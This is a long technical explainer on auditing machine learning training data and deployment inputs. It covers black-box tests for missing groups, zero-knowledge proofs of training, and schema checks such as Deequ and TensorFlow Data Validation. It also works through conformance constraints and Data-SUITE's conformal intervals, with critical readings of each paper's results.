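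The model could still be much less accurate for the missing group. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, trained warfarin models on White patients only. The average squared error was 1.15 for White patients and 6.77 for Asian patients. The clinics would not learn this from the audit, and a batch test would probably miss two Asian patients in the next batch of 500.

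The auditor could have found the gap by comparing the training sample with the city's population instead of the clinics' patients. If the developers had picked 100 adults at random from the city, the chance of getting no Asian adults would have been about two in ten billion. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) quotes a draft of the EU's AI Act that also required datasets to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system would be used.

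Population figures are limited, though, because a census usually has ages and ethnicities but no blood tests. A model also doesn't always perform worse on a group missing from its training data. When Juarez and colleagues trained income models only on men, the models were right for 79.0% of men and 78.7% of women. To tell whether a gap in the training data matters, the auditor needs to know the correct answers for some members of the missing group.

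Labels need a separate check because an input audit doesn't cover them. An auditor can ask experts to relabel a random part of the sample. If they find 10 errors in 200 records, the error rate is probably between about 2% and 9%.

If the training sample contains errors, the check can flag improvements in the data. For example, if a clinic's scales added two kilograms to every weight in the training data, repairing the scales may set off an alarm. The alarm is still useful, because the model learned from the wrong weights and may do worse on the correct ones. Errors also weaken any rules that an algorithm learns from the sample, because it has to allow for the records that break them.

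### Trusting a sample someone else collected

Auditors usually depend on the provider for the reference sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a party that selects its own sample can make it look representative. An auditor therefore needs to examine the records and also get evidence of where the sample came from.

A cryptographic commitment stops the provider from changing the data later. The provider combines the data with a secret random number, computes a fingerprint of the result and publishes it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it won't match if the provider later produces different data. Making a commitment takes little computation, but a provider can commit to a false dataset as easily as to a real one. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies models relative to a committed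 dataset and explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider forges that dataset.

A commitment to the data also doesn't show that the model learned from them. A zero-knowledge proof of training does, without revealing either the data or the model. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define what the provider has to prove as

C_M = Com(M; r), C_D = Com(D; ρ), M = Train(D)

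where M is the model, D is the dataset, Com is the commitment function, r and ρ are secret random numbers, and Train is a public training procedure. The auditor sees only the two commitments and the proof. If the proof is valid, the provider must have a dataset and a model that fit all three equations.

Their protocol is for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and is popular for tables of data. It checks the finished trees instead of repeating the training. For example, it confirms that each split was the best one available. Ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines, so they wrote a fixed-precision version, whose accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's. Their simpler version for random forests, another tree method, was three to six times faster than an earlier protocol.

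*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) adds a second step for neural networks. After the provider has proved the training, an auditor can request any calculation on the committed data and model, and receives the answer with a proof that it is correct. In principle, an auditor could send the deployment inputs and request the result of a two-sample test without seeing any training records. The paper doesn't try this. The closest calculation for which it reports a cost is a set of summary statistics by group, which cost $108 for 1,020 training images. Proving the training of an image model cost as little as $282 if the provider accepted a loss of up to 1% in accuracy. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds. But the proof doesn't help if someone tampered with the data before the provider committed to them.

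Proving how a large model was trained is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a fairly small image network. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. The paper's own system proves how well a committed language model does on texts that the auditor chooses after the commitment. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the proof shows nothing about which data the model learned from.

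*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does cover the data, but only for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. Its proofs show that the provider used only permitted records from a committed set and kept to agreed quotas. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says the field is beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs, so an auditor should not expect most providers to have one.

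### Proving one fact about the training data

Sometimes the auditor needs only one fact about the training data, such as the share of women in it. Duddu and colleagues call a proof of such a fact "distributional property attestation", and they compare a method that needs little computation with one that needs much more.

In the method that needs less computation, the auditor trains 1,000 models on samples with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's first layer of weights. For census data this took about an hour on one graphics processor. The classifier was always right when the training data had no women or only women, but it performed poorly on shares in the middle, where most real datasets are. When the requirement was 40% to 60% women and wrong acceptances were limited to 5%, the auditor accepted only 13% of the models that met the requirement.

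The more compute-intensive method uses two servers, each of which receives a random-looking part of every value. Together they count the records and retrain the model, but neither can read the data alone. This method makes no mistakes as long as the servers don't collude. In the experiments, it took 18 to 35 minutes per model and transferred 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of data, nearly all of it for the training. Duddu and colleagues suggest starting with the classifier and letting a rejected provider ask for the two-server calculation.

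The provider can also use secure hardware, running the training or the count in a protected part of a chip that signs a record of the inputs and outputs. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes an earlier system, Laminator, that does this on Intel chips. *Atlas* (2025) cites tests in which secure hardware slowed the fine-tuning of models like Llama 2 by less than 10%. The auditor has to trust both the hardware and an authority that says which measurements correspond to the required property.

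None of these attestations gives the auditor a reference sample. A training set can have the right share of women and still contain no women over 60.

### Inferring the training population from queries

An outside auditor may get no cooperation, so Juarez and colleagues designed a method that needs only queries to the model. It relies on overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on records close to the ones it learned from. If a model was trained only on men, its behavior on men and women would therefore differ from that of a model trained on both.

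The auditor first collects data from the population that the model should represent and trains a comparison model on it. A simple classifier then learns to tell the audited model from the comparison model by how accurate each is on a set of queries. If the classifier does much better on one group's records than on the other's, the training data may have underrepresented one group. To see how large that difference gets by chance, the auditor repeats the procedure with pairs of models that were both trained on data from the intended population.

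When a group was completely missing from training, the method distinguished skewed training sets from balanced ones with an AUC of 80% to 100%. Comparing the model's accuracy for the two groups did better on one face dataset (99.6%, against 79.7% for the method) but much worse on the income data (61%, against 99%). The results also depend heavily on the group being almost absent from training, as the warfarin models show.

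| Asian share of training data | Error, White patients | Error, Asian patients | AUC of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 | 6.77 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 1.52 | 92% |
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.12 | 63% |
| 30% | 1.23 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 0.95 | 49% |

When Asian patients make up 40% of the training set, the method does no better than chance. This weakness is less serious because models trained on sets with at least 20% Asian patients made smaller errors for Asian patients than for White ones. The method was good at finding the training sets that did the most harm.

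The auditor must know which learning algorithm the provider used, have data from the intended population, and train several models. Juarez and colleagues did not measure how often a positive finding would be correct in practice, because that depends on how common skewed training sets are. A positive finding is a good reason to ask the provider for the training data, but it does not give the auditor any records to compare new inputs with.

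Researchers have since developed tests for whether a group appeared in the training data at all, according to *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025). Providers can weaken the signal that such methods use. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) links this weakening to fine-tuning for fairness, so a provider trying to treat groups more equally might also make its training population harder to infer.

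## Rules and constraints learned from the training table

An auditor who has a good reference sample can turn it into a list of rules and check new records against them. The simplest list is a schema, which gives each column's type, its permitted values or range, and how often it may be empty. Software can draft a schema, but the rules usually cover one column at a time, so they miss records whose values are normal individually but not in combination. Conformance constraints catch some of these records with rules that combine several numeric columns.

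### Schemas

*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Deequ, Amazon's system for checking tables, which suggests rules based on a sample. If a column has no gaps in the sample, Deequ suggests that it should never have any. If a column has only a few distinct values, it suggests allowing only those. If the lowest number in a column is zero, it may suggest allowing only positive values.

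For a column with some gaps, Deequ calculates a confidence interval for the share of values present and uses the lower end as the minimum. If 900 of 1,000 patients in the sample have a recorded weight, a 95% interval starts at about 88%, so the rule requires weights for at least that share of patients. But if new patients arrive in batches of 100, and 90% of all patients still have a recorded weight, about 30% of the batches will break the rule by chance, because the interval doesn't account for random variation between batches. Schelter and colleagues expect a person to review every suggestion, partly because a rule that fits the sample may not hold for future data.

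Google's system, TensorFlow Data Validation, also starts from a schema. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argue in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy. A common source of these errors is training-serving skew, a difference between the training data and the deployment inputs, or serving data. Mismatched preprocessing often causes it, as with the missing blood pressures in the earlier example. Engineers can limit how much a column's distribution may differ between the training and serving data, and set a separate limit for consecutive batches.

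The system caught a fault of this kind for a team that used machine learning to improve how apps collect customer feedback. One text column in the serving data had values that never appeared in the training data. The team found that the training data used capitals inside words and the serving data was all lower case, as if one had "PhotoEditor" and the other "photoeditor". A person would read these as the same word, but the model had not been trained on the second one. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved.

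Amazon Web Services (AWS) sold a similar check as a service called SageMaker Model Monitor. According to AWS's *Model Monitor FAQs*, the service creates baseline statistics and constraints from the training data, then checks a live model on a schedule. AWS no longer accepts new customers for it and plans no new features, according to *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*. An auditor may still find it in use at existing customers.

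Rules drafted from data alone tend to be too strict in some places and too loose in others. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates this with an invented travel company that uses Deequ to check each night's bookings. On the first night, a completed booking has no email address. Deequ has no learned rule requiring one, so the batch passes and the program that emails discounts crashes. On the second night, Deequ rejects a batch because of a new location code and a rare guest category, both harmless. The engineers override the alarm, and a program that prepares data to train a model crashes because it divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero that night. Each revenue figure is acceptable on its own, and the fault is visible only in the batch as a whole.

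The results below come from Chen, Phani and Schelter's *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026). Their own system uses a language model to read the code that will process the data, infer what that code assumes, and write the assumptions as rules. They tested it on 60 programs and 125 batches with deliberately added errors.

| System | Share of alarms that were right | Share of harmful batches caught |
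|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 65.8% | 14.4% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 70.5% | 86.6% |

These results probably overstate PrismaDV's performance, because a language model also helped write the 60 programs and the assumptions that counted as correct. Still, Deequ's suggestions missed about six in seven harmful batches, so an auditor shouldn't treat a pass from an unedited schema as strong evidence that a batch is harmless. PrismaDV also needs the program's source code, which an outside auditor may not have.

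### Rules that combine columns

Deequ lets engineers write rules that involve two or more columns, but it bases its own suggestions on single columns to keep the computation manageable on tables with billions of rows. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that automatically learns rules across numeric columns. Each rule multiplies each column by a fixed number, adds the results, and requires the total, called a projection, to stay within a range.

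Their main example is a table of flights. For a daytime flight, the arrival time minus the departure time should be close to the duration, so the projection

F = arrival − departure − duration

should be near zero. The times below are all in one time zone, and durations are in minutes.

| Flight | Departure | Arrival | Duration | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 2 | 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
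| 3 | 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 4 | 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 5 (overnight) | 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

Suppose the training sample contains only the first four flights. The bounds are the mean plus or minus four standard deviations. For F the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 3.64, so a flight conforms if F is between −15.1 and 14.1. Fariha and colleagues chose these bounds over the lowest and highest training values because one odd record can move those extremes a long way. If F follows a normal distribution, more than 99.99% of records fall inside the bounds. For any distribution, at most one training record in 16 can fall outside them.

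A record inside the bounds has a violation score of 0. Outside them, the score is

1 − e^(−z)

where z is the distance to the nearest bound, divided by the standard deviation. A flight with F = 17 scores 0.55 and one with F = 20 scores 0.80. The overnight flight is about 1,423 minutes below the lower bound, which makes z about 391 and the score practically 1.

A range check on each column can miss this kind of problem. For example, a record might list a flight that leaves at 10:20, arrives at 12:20 and lasts 230 minutes. All three values appear in the training sample, but F is −110 and the score is again almost 1.

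The overnight flight is fine, but the table leaves out the arrival date, so 06:10 the next morning looks like 06:10 on the day of departure. If the auditor adds 24 hours (1,440 minutes) to the arrival time, F becomes 2 and the flight conforms. Whether a record is consistent with the training sample therefore depends on how the data are encoded. If the auditor adds the 24 hours only to their own copy, the alarm will stop, but the model will still get a flight that appears to land 16 hours before it takes off.

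### Why the narrowest combinations make the best rules

Columns can be combined in infinitely many ways, and most combinations make poor rules. Fariha and colleagues give an example with three training records, (1, 1.1), (2, 1.7) and (3, 3.2), in which X and Y rise together. A new record, (0, 4), has a low X and a high Y. It is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean of X and 2.3 from the mean of Y, so it passes a check that allows four standard deviations on each. But X − Y barely varies in the training records, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the new record's value of −4 is more than 18 standard deviations from the mean.

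They prove that, in general, two projections with a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction can be combined into a third with a smaller standard deviation than either. The new rule is at least as strict as both old ones for any record that goes against the correlation, as (0, 4) does. That record's two deviations add up in the new projection, while the ordinary variation in the training records mostly cancels out. Repeating this step merges strongly correlated rules into narrower ones.

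Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated combinations of columns and sorts them by how much they vary. Analysts normally keep the high-variance combinations, which describe the main differences between records, and discard the rest. For conformance constraints, the low-variance combinations are more useful, because a combination whose value hardly changed across the training sample gives a narrow range that few unusual records will fall within.

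If every column has a mean of zero, PCA finds the lowest-variance projection there is. (The coefficients need a fixed overall size, or dividing them all by a thousand would appear to make a better rule.)

### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Keep only the numeric columns, and add a column in which every value is 1.
2. Multiply the transpose of this table by the table itself, which gives a small square matrix, and compute the matrix's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of coefficients, one per column.
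3. Drop the coefficient for the added column and rescale the others so that their squares sum to 1. Each list is now a projection.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each projection over the training sample, and set the bounds.
5. Give each rule the weight 1 / log(2 + σ), where σ is its standard deviation, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1.

A record's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on all the rules. With n records and m columns, building the matrix takes time proportional to nm², and finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to m³. The computer can read the records one at a time because each adds a separate term to the matrix. Fariha and colleagues report that six million records with about 40 columns took a few seconds.

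Once the rules are learned, the check needs only their coefficients, bounds and weights, so a provider could give an auditor the rules without the training records. The auditor would have to trust that the provider had learned the rules from the right sample.

The weights make the overall score harder to interpret because they depend on the units of measurement. If two rules have standard deviations of 3.64 and 150 minutes, the first gets 74% of the weight. Converting both to hours lowers its share to 68%, although the flights are the same. Averaging can also hide a serious violation. With 36 equally weighted rules, a record that completely breaks one and satisfies the others scores only about 0.03 overall. An auditor should look at the highest individual scores as well as the average.

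One set of rules may not suit the whole table, so the algorithm also learns separate rules for each value in any text or category column with 50 or fewer distinct values, such as the month. A record with a value that never appeared in training automatically scores 1 on that column's rules. If the training flights were all in May, June and July, every August flight would violate the month rules, even one that was on time and correctly recorded.

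The rules can be difficult to explain, too. On the full flight data, the algorithm did not find the rule about arrival, departure and duration in its simple form. It found

0.7 × arrival − 0.7 × departure − 0.14 × duration − 0.07 × distance ≈ 0

which blends that rule with another, that a flight takes about 0.12 minutes per mile. Fariha and colleagues built a separate tool, ExTuNe, to find which columns are responsible for a violation. It replaces one value with the training average and counts how many more values it must change before the record conforms. If it needs K more changes, the column's responsibility is 1 / (K + 1). When they learned the rules from patients without cardiovascular disease and checked patients with it, the tool picked out blood pressure as a key cause.

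### Do violations predict errors?

To test whether predictions are worse when inputs violate the constraints, Fariha and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict arrival delays, using data on 5.4 million daytime flights from 2008. They learned the constraints from the same flights without using the delays.

| Flights | Average violation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Training, daytime | 0.02% | 18.95 |
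| New, daytime | 0.02% | 18.89 |
| New, overnight | 27.68% | 80.54 |
| New, mixed | 8.87% | 38.60 |

The model's error was more than four times as high on overnight flights, and the constraints detected the problem without using the actual delays. The mixed row adds little evidence, because both of its figures are what an average would give if 32% of the flights were overnight. They would match even if violations did not indicate which individual flights the model got wrong.

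A better test is to look at single flights. In a sample of 1,000 from the mixed set, every flight with a high violation also had a high prediction error. A few flights with low violations also had high errors. This is good evidence that the check worked for overnight flights, but it mostly concerns one cause of error, which the researchers chose because it breaks a linear rule.

Their second dataset had 36 numeric columns of motion-sensor data from 15 people who were lying, sitting, standing, walking or running. They trained a classifier to recognise each person from the three sedentary activities, then tested it on data with a growing share of walking and running. Average violation and loss of accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.99. But mixing the activities could produce a correlation this high by itself. If walking and running data have higher violations and lower accuracy,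 increasing their share raises average violation and accuracy loss in a straight line, however weak the link is within each activity.

The violations also depended on which activity the constraints were learned from. Running data scored an average of 0.71 on constraints learned from standing, while standing data scored 0 on constraints learned from running. Fariha and colleagues explain that someone who is walking also stands for brief moments, but someone who is standing does not walk. If a model's training sample contained only runners and its users all stood still, these constraints would not detect the change, though a test that compares whole batches probably would.

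#### Noisier training data

Noise in the training sample increases the standard deviations and so widens the bounds. To measure the effect, Fariha and colleagues trained on sedentary data, tested on walking and running, and gradually mixed walking and running data into the training sample. Violations and the loss of accuracy both fell, with a correlation of 0.82 between them. They consider the weaker constraints desirable because the model had become more robust.

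That conclusion depends on what the noise is. Here the noise was correctly recorded data of the same kind as the test data, so the model could learn from it. Typing errors would widen the bounds just as much, but the model would learn nothing useful from them.

A small amount of contamination in the training sample can disable a rule. Suppose the sample contains 99 daytime flights, whose F averages zero with a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes, and one overnight flight with F = −1,438. The overnight flight widens the bounds from about 14 minutes either side of zero to roughly −587 and 558, so a flight whose times are wrong by eight hours would pass. If six of the 100 training flights are overnight, even overnight flights satisfy the rule. An auditor can look for such cases by plotting each low-variance projection over the training sample and checking for a second cluster.

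#### Measuring gradual change

Averaging the violation scores over a batch measures drift, or how far the data have moved from the training sample. In one experiment, each of the 15 people began with one activity, and the researchers switched them to another, one person at a time. The average violation rose with each switch. A version of PCA that learned one set of rules for everybody did not detect the change, because the group was still doing a mixture of activities. Conformance constraints detected it by learning separate rules for each person.

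Fariha and colleagues also compared their method with three others on 16 artificial datasets that change over time. By their account, it matched the true pattern of drift on all 16. PCA-SPLL, which also uses low-variance components, failed on three datasets where the change was visible only within separate classes. The other two, both versions of CD, keep the high-variance components and registered noise as drift. The researchers judged this from graphs of the drift each method measured over time, rescaled from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't show how often each would raise a false alarm at a fixed threshold.

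The wins on those three datasets may not carry over to an input audit. In the dataset the paper illustrates, the points hardly seem to move unless the viewer knows each point's class. The class appears to be what a model would have to predict, which an auditor usually doesn't have for deployment inputs.

### Are the constraints "sound and complete"?

Fariha and colleagues say that conformance constraints provide a "sound and complete" procedure for detecting unsafe records. A sound procedure flags only unsafe records, and a complete one flags all of them. Whether the claim is true depends on what "unsafe" means.

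The definition of an unsafe record starts with a class of models, such as all linear functions. A record t is unsafe if the class contains two models, f and g, that both give the correct answer for every training record but disagree about t. The training data can't show which of the two the developers ended up with, so nobody should rely on the prediction for t.

For example, suppose the training records are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3), with answers 1, 2 and 3. One linear model returns the second number, and another returns the sum of both numbers. They agree on all three records because the first number is always 0. The new record (1, 4) is unsafe because the two models give different answers, 4 and 5. The record (0, 4) is safe because every linear model that fits the training data gives 4. The rule "the first number must be 0" separates the safe records from the unsafe ones perfectly.

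Similarly, if arrival time always equals departure time plus duration in the flight training data, a model can use either the arrival time or the sum and make the same predictions. On an overnight flight, the two versions make different predictions.

The proof that a perfect rule always exists uses the rule that all models in the class that fit the training data must agree about the record. By definition, a record is unsafe exactly when it breaks this rule. The proof doesn't show how to compute the rule, which depends on the correct answers for the training data. The algorithm never uses those answers, and nothing guarantees that its four-standard-deviation bounds match the perfect rule.

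The definition also fails for some model classes. If the class contains every possible function, two models can agree on the whole training sample and disagree anywhere else, so every record outside the sample is unsafe and the perfect rule rejects all new data. If no model in the class fits the training data exactly, there are no two models to disagree, so no record is unsafe. This happened in the flight experiment, where the linear regression had a mean error of 18.95 on its own training data and would have found an exact fit if there had been one. By the strict definition, even the overnight flights were safe.

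Fariha and colleagues prove a weaker but more practical result for exact rules, where a projection is zero for every training record. Any new record that breaks such a rule is unsafe if three conditions hold:

- some model in the class fits all the training answers exactly;
- the training data contain at least two different answers;
- the class is flexible enough that adding the rule to a model, in a particular way, gives another model in the class.

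Under these conditions the check is sound but not complete, since other unsafe records may satisfy the rule. The last condition matters in the small example because if the class contained only models that ignore the first number, (1, 4) would be safe, but the rule would still flag it.

Real data are noisy, and for such data the paper gives an argument instead of a proof. If two models nearly agree on the training sample, the difference between them has low variance there, so it would make a good constraint. The argument is most convincing for linear models, because the difference between two of them is also linear, and the algorithm looks for linear rules. Fariha and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints can flag records the model gets right, for instance when the model ignores the columns involved, and can miss unsafe records when the relationship between columns is curved.

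The sine and cosine of a wind direction have a curved relationship. Suppose a table stores each direction as these two values, and the training sample covers all directions equally. Every genuine record lies on a circle around (0, 0). If a broken sensor reports zero for both values, the record lies at the centre of the circle and doesn't represent any direction. But the centre is also the average of the training records, so it is in the middle of every linear rule's range and its violation score is 0.

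## Predicting a plausible range for every feature

Data-SUITE, a 2022 method by Seedat and colleagues, predicts a separate range for each value from the record that contains it, whereas a linear rule has the same limits for every record. A weight of 25 kg can then be normal for a seven-year-old but far out of range for an adult. The method looks for in-distribution records, meaning those the training distribution does produce, that are unlike most of the training sample.

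It has four steps:

1. Generate extra training records that imitate the real ones.
2. Compress every record into a shorter list of numbers.
3. For each column, train a model to reconstruct the original value from the compressed record.
4. Use the reconstruction errors to put an interval around each reconstructed value.

The last step relies on conformal prediction, a general way to turn a model's past errors into a range for its next prediction.

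### Conformal prediction

Suppose a model estimates patients' weights from their heights. An auditor tries it on ten patients who were not in its training data. The errors in kilograms, from smallest to largest, are

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 21

The model predicts 70 kg for an eleventh patient. If this patient is exchangeable with the other ten, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among all eleven errors. It has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of being among the nine smallest, in which case it is at most 13 kg. The interval from 57 to 83 kg therefore has an 82% chance of containing the patient's weight.

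Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the general rule. With n errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the auditor uses the error at position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten errors and a miss rate of 20%, that is the ninth. For a miss rate of 5% it is the eleventh, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors.

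The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because larger errors lead to wider ranges. But it holds only on average over all records. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else. Its predicted ranges still include the right answer 90% of the time, so it reaches 90% coverage. Similarly, an input check with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag everybody in a group that makes up 5% of patients, and nobody else. Guaranteeing the same coverage for every possible input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or uselessly wide ranges.

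### How Data-SUITE builds an interval

Seedat and colleagues use a copula to generate extra records, as many as there are real ones. A copula describes how columns vary together, separately from how each column varies on its own. The software converts each value to its rank on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates which ranks tend to occur together. It then draws new combinations of ranks and converts them back into values. A vine copula builds this description from pairs of columns, so a table with ten columns needs 45 pairs.

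Data-SUITE compresses the records with principal component analysis. It keeps the combinations of columns that vary most, whereas conformance constraints use those that vary least. It keeps half as many combinations as there are columns, so a record of ten values becomes five numbers. For each column, a decision tree then predicts the original value from the compressed record.

Some records are harder to reconstruct than others, so another model predicts how large the error is likely to be. Each calibration record, which the researchers set aside for this purpose, gets a normalised score:

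score = |x_i − x̂_i| / σ_i(x)

where x_i is the recorded value in column i, x̂_i is its reconstruction and σ_i(x) is the predicted size of the error. The conformal rule picks a threshold ε from these scores, just as it picked 13 kg in the weight example. The interval for a new record runs from

x̂_i − ε σ_i(x) to x̂_i + ε σ_i(x)

If ε is 2.5, a weight with a predicted error of 2 kg gets an interval 10 kg wide, and one with a predicted error of 8 kg gets an interval 40 kg wide. Training the models and computing all the intervals took one to four minutes on a laptop for each of the real datasets described below.

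Seedat and colleagues stress that the decision tree is never given the value it is reconstructing, but it is given a compressed record computed partly from that value. Suppose a table contains two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart, both scaled so that an average patient scores 0. Compressing the two to one number keeps their average. If someone enters an average patient's second reading as 4, the average becomes 2, and the trees reconstruct both readings as about 2. The wrong reading then differs from its reconstruction by about 2 instead of 4, and the correct reading also differs by about 2. The mistake is therefore harder to detect, and the auditor can't tell which reading is wrong.

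### Inconsistent and uncertain records

Data-SUITE classifies a record as inconsistent if more than half of its values fall outside their 95% intervals. It would therefore not flag a record with ten values if the only one outside its interval were a weight of 700 kg.

The high threshold prevents false alarms. If ten columns were independent, about 40% of ordinary records would have at least one value outside its 95% interval, but only about three in a million would have six or more. An auditor who wants to catch single wrong values should check each value separately and use wider intervals.

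The uncertainty of a record is the average width of its intervals, each divided by the range of its column:

uncertainty = (1/d) Σ (r_i − l_i) / (b_i − a_i)

Here d is the number of columns, l_i and r_i are the ends of the interval for column i, and a_i and b_i are the lowest and highest values that column can take. Seedat and colleagues rank records by uncertainty without setting a cut-off, so every batch has a most uncertain half, even if the data have not changed.

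The software package climb, which reuses the Data-SUITE code, shows how this can mislead. Its tool splits one dataset at random, so there is no shift to find, but it normally still lists 40% of the test records as ones the model may get wrong. It ranks the test records only by the interval for the first column. It also looks up their positions in the full table instead of the test set, so it generally shows the wrong records as examples. Its settings also differ from the paper's. It uses 90% intervals by default, and it counts a value as outside only if the value misses the interval by more than 5% of the interval's width.

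Some impossible records pass whatever threshold the auditor sets. In the earlier example, a broken wind sensor reports zero for both the sine and the cosine of the direction. When the sine is zero, the cosine should be 1 or −1. An interval that includes both values also includes 0, so the record passes.

### Do the verdicts predict errors?

Seedat and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three related numbers per record. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the third number from the other two, then added random noise to some test records. In climb's copy of the code, the noise affects only one of the numbers.

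| Records | Squared error, 10% altered | Squared error, 50% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records without noise | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| All test records | 0.222 | 0.889 |
| 100 most certain, Data-SUITE | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| 100 most certain, best other method | 0.112 | 0.296 |
| Inconsistent records | 0.595 | 2.322 |

When half the records had noise, the 100 that Data-SUITE ranked as most certain had less than a quarter of the average error. Their error was still almost three times that of clean data, so some of them must have been noisy. Interval width may not explain all of the reduction in error, because the ranking function in climb first removes records whose value is outside its interval.

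The experiment also compared two ways of estimating uncertainty. Model-based methods estimate how unsure a particular model is of its prediction, while data-based methods estimate how unusual the input values are, whichever model uses them. Seedat and colleagues applied five standard methods in both ways, and the data-based version gave the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. But they had damaged the inputs without changing the relation between inputs and answers, which favours data-based methods.

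A data-based method can't detect when an ordinary input has an unpredictable answer. In the invented blood-test example, half the patients had a high result and 40% of those were ill. The result is common, so no input check would flag it, but any yes-or-no prediction for these patients will often be wrong. Zhou and colleagues handle such cases by training an "audit model" to predict when the original model will be wrong. This requires correct answers for some of the new records, but not the original training data.

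#### Three real datasets

For the real data, Seedat and colleagues trained a random forest and compared its accuracy on the most certain and the most uncertain test records. They repeated this comparison for 20 group sizes, from 5% to 100% of the test set, and averaged the differences. A score of 0.11 means the model was on average 11 percentage points more accurate on the certain group. A negative score means it was less accurate on that group.

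| Test | Data-SUITE | Best of six other methods | Worst of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer deaths, US to UK | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Income (Adult dataset) | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Electricity prices | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The income score is remarkably high. The highest possible score is about 0.67, because groups larger than half the test set overlap and are identical at 100%. The income score is probably high because of how Seedat and colleagues divided the data. In the code included in climb, every woman in the training sample earns more than $50,000 and every woman in the test set earns $50,000 or less. On the public dataset, this code produces 15,378 training records and 14,784 test records, the same sizes that Seedat and colleagues report.

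A model that learns from this sample that women have high incomes will be wrong about every woman in the test set. That is an extreme concept shift, but the inputs change too: women make up 7% of the training sample and 59% of the test set. An auditor could have noticed that change by counting the women in each set. The score shows that Data-SUITE can find a very large change, but it is little evidence of whether it can find subtle ones.

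The electricity data come from an Australian market, and the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. In the same code, a third of the test records directly follow the training period, and the rest begin about 14 months after it ends. Data-SUITE did not use the date, but the records it ranked as uncertain were mostly the later ones. This is better evidence than the income result because the shift came from real changes in consumption habits rather than being engineered by the researchers.

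The prostate cancer test is the closest to an ordinary audit because its model was trained on American patients and used on British ones. Data-SUITE's lead here is small. The scores of 0.11 and 0.08 have reported uncertainties of 0.015 and 0.02, so the best alternative may be about as good.

The ranking revealed a difference that was not visible in the overall figures. PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, had about the same distribution in both countries. But the British patients whom Data-SUITE ranked as uncertain differed from the most similar American patients in PSA, treatments and other illnesses. Rare patients have few close matches anywhere, so an auditor should repeat the comparison with held-out American patients before attributing the difference to the country.

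#### Are the flagged records outliers?

Seedat and colleagues ran four standard outlier detectors on the same data. The records these detectors flagged had only a 1% to 18% overlap with those Data-SUITE had flagged, and the detectors' average confidence was between 5% and 50%. The researchers concluded that the records Data-SUITE had flagged were unlikely to be out-of-distribution.

The low overlap shows that the methods disagree, but not which of them is right about where the training distribution ends. A detector that picked 10% of the records at random would also have low overlap with Data-SUITE, since it would on average pick 10% of the records Data-SUITE flagged. Still, the disagreement suggests that an auditor who already runs an outlier detector could learn something new from Data-SUITE.

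### What 95% coverage means for detection

On the artificial data, Data-SUITE's intervals had 95% to 97% coverage, even when half the test records had noise. Seedat and colleagues treat this as a reason for users to trust the method. But a check can detect an altered value only if it falls outside its interval, and every value outside lowers the coverage.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 records have noise in one column, and 96% of the recorded values in that column are inside their intervals. Then only 40 values are outside, so the check misses at least 460 of the 500 altered ones. If the 96% is an average over all three columns, up to 120 of the altered values could be outside, and the check still misses at least 380. This is a poor detection rate, even though some of the noise was too slight to matter and the large error on inconsistent records suggests that the check found some of the worst cases.

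The paper defines coverage as how often the interval contains the "true value", which could also mean the value before the noise was added. High coverage would then show that the intervals are useful for repairing damaged records, but it would not measure detection.

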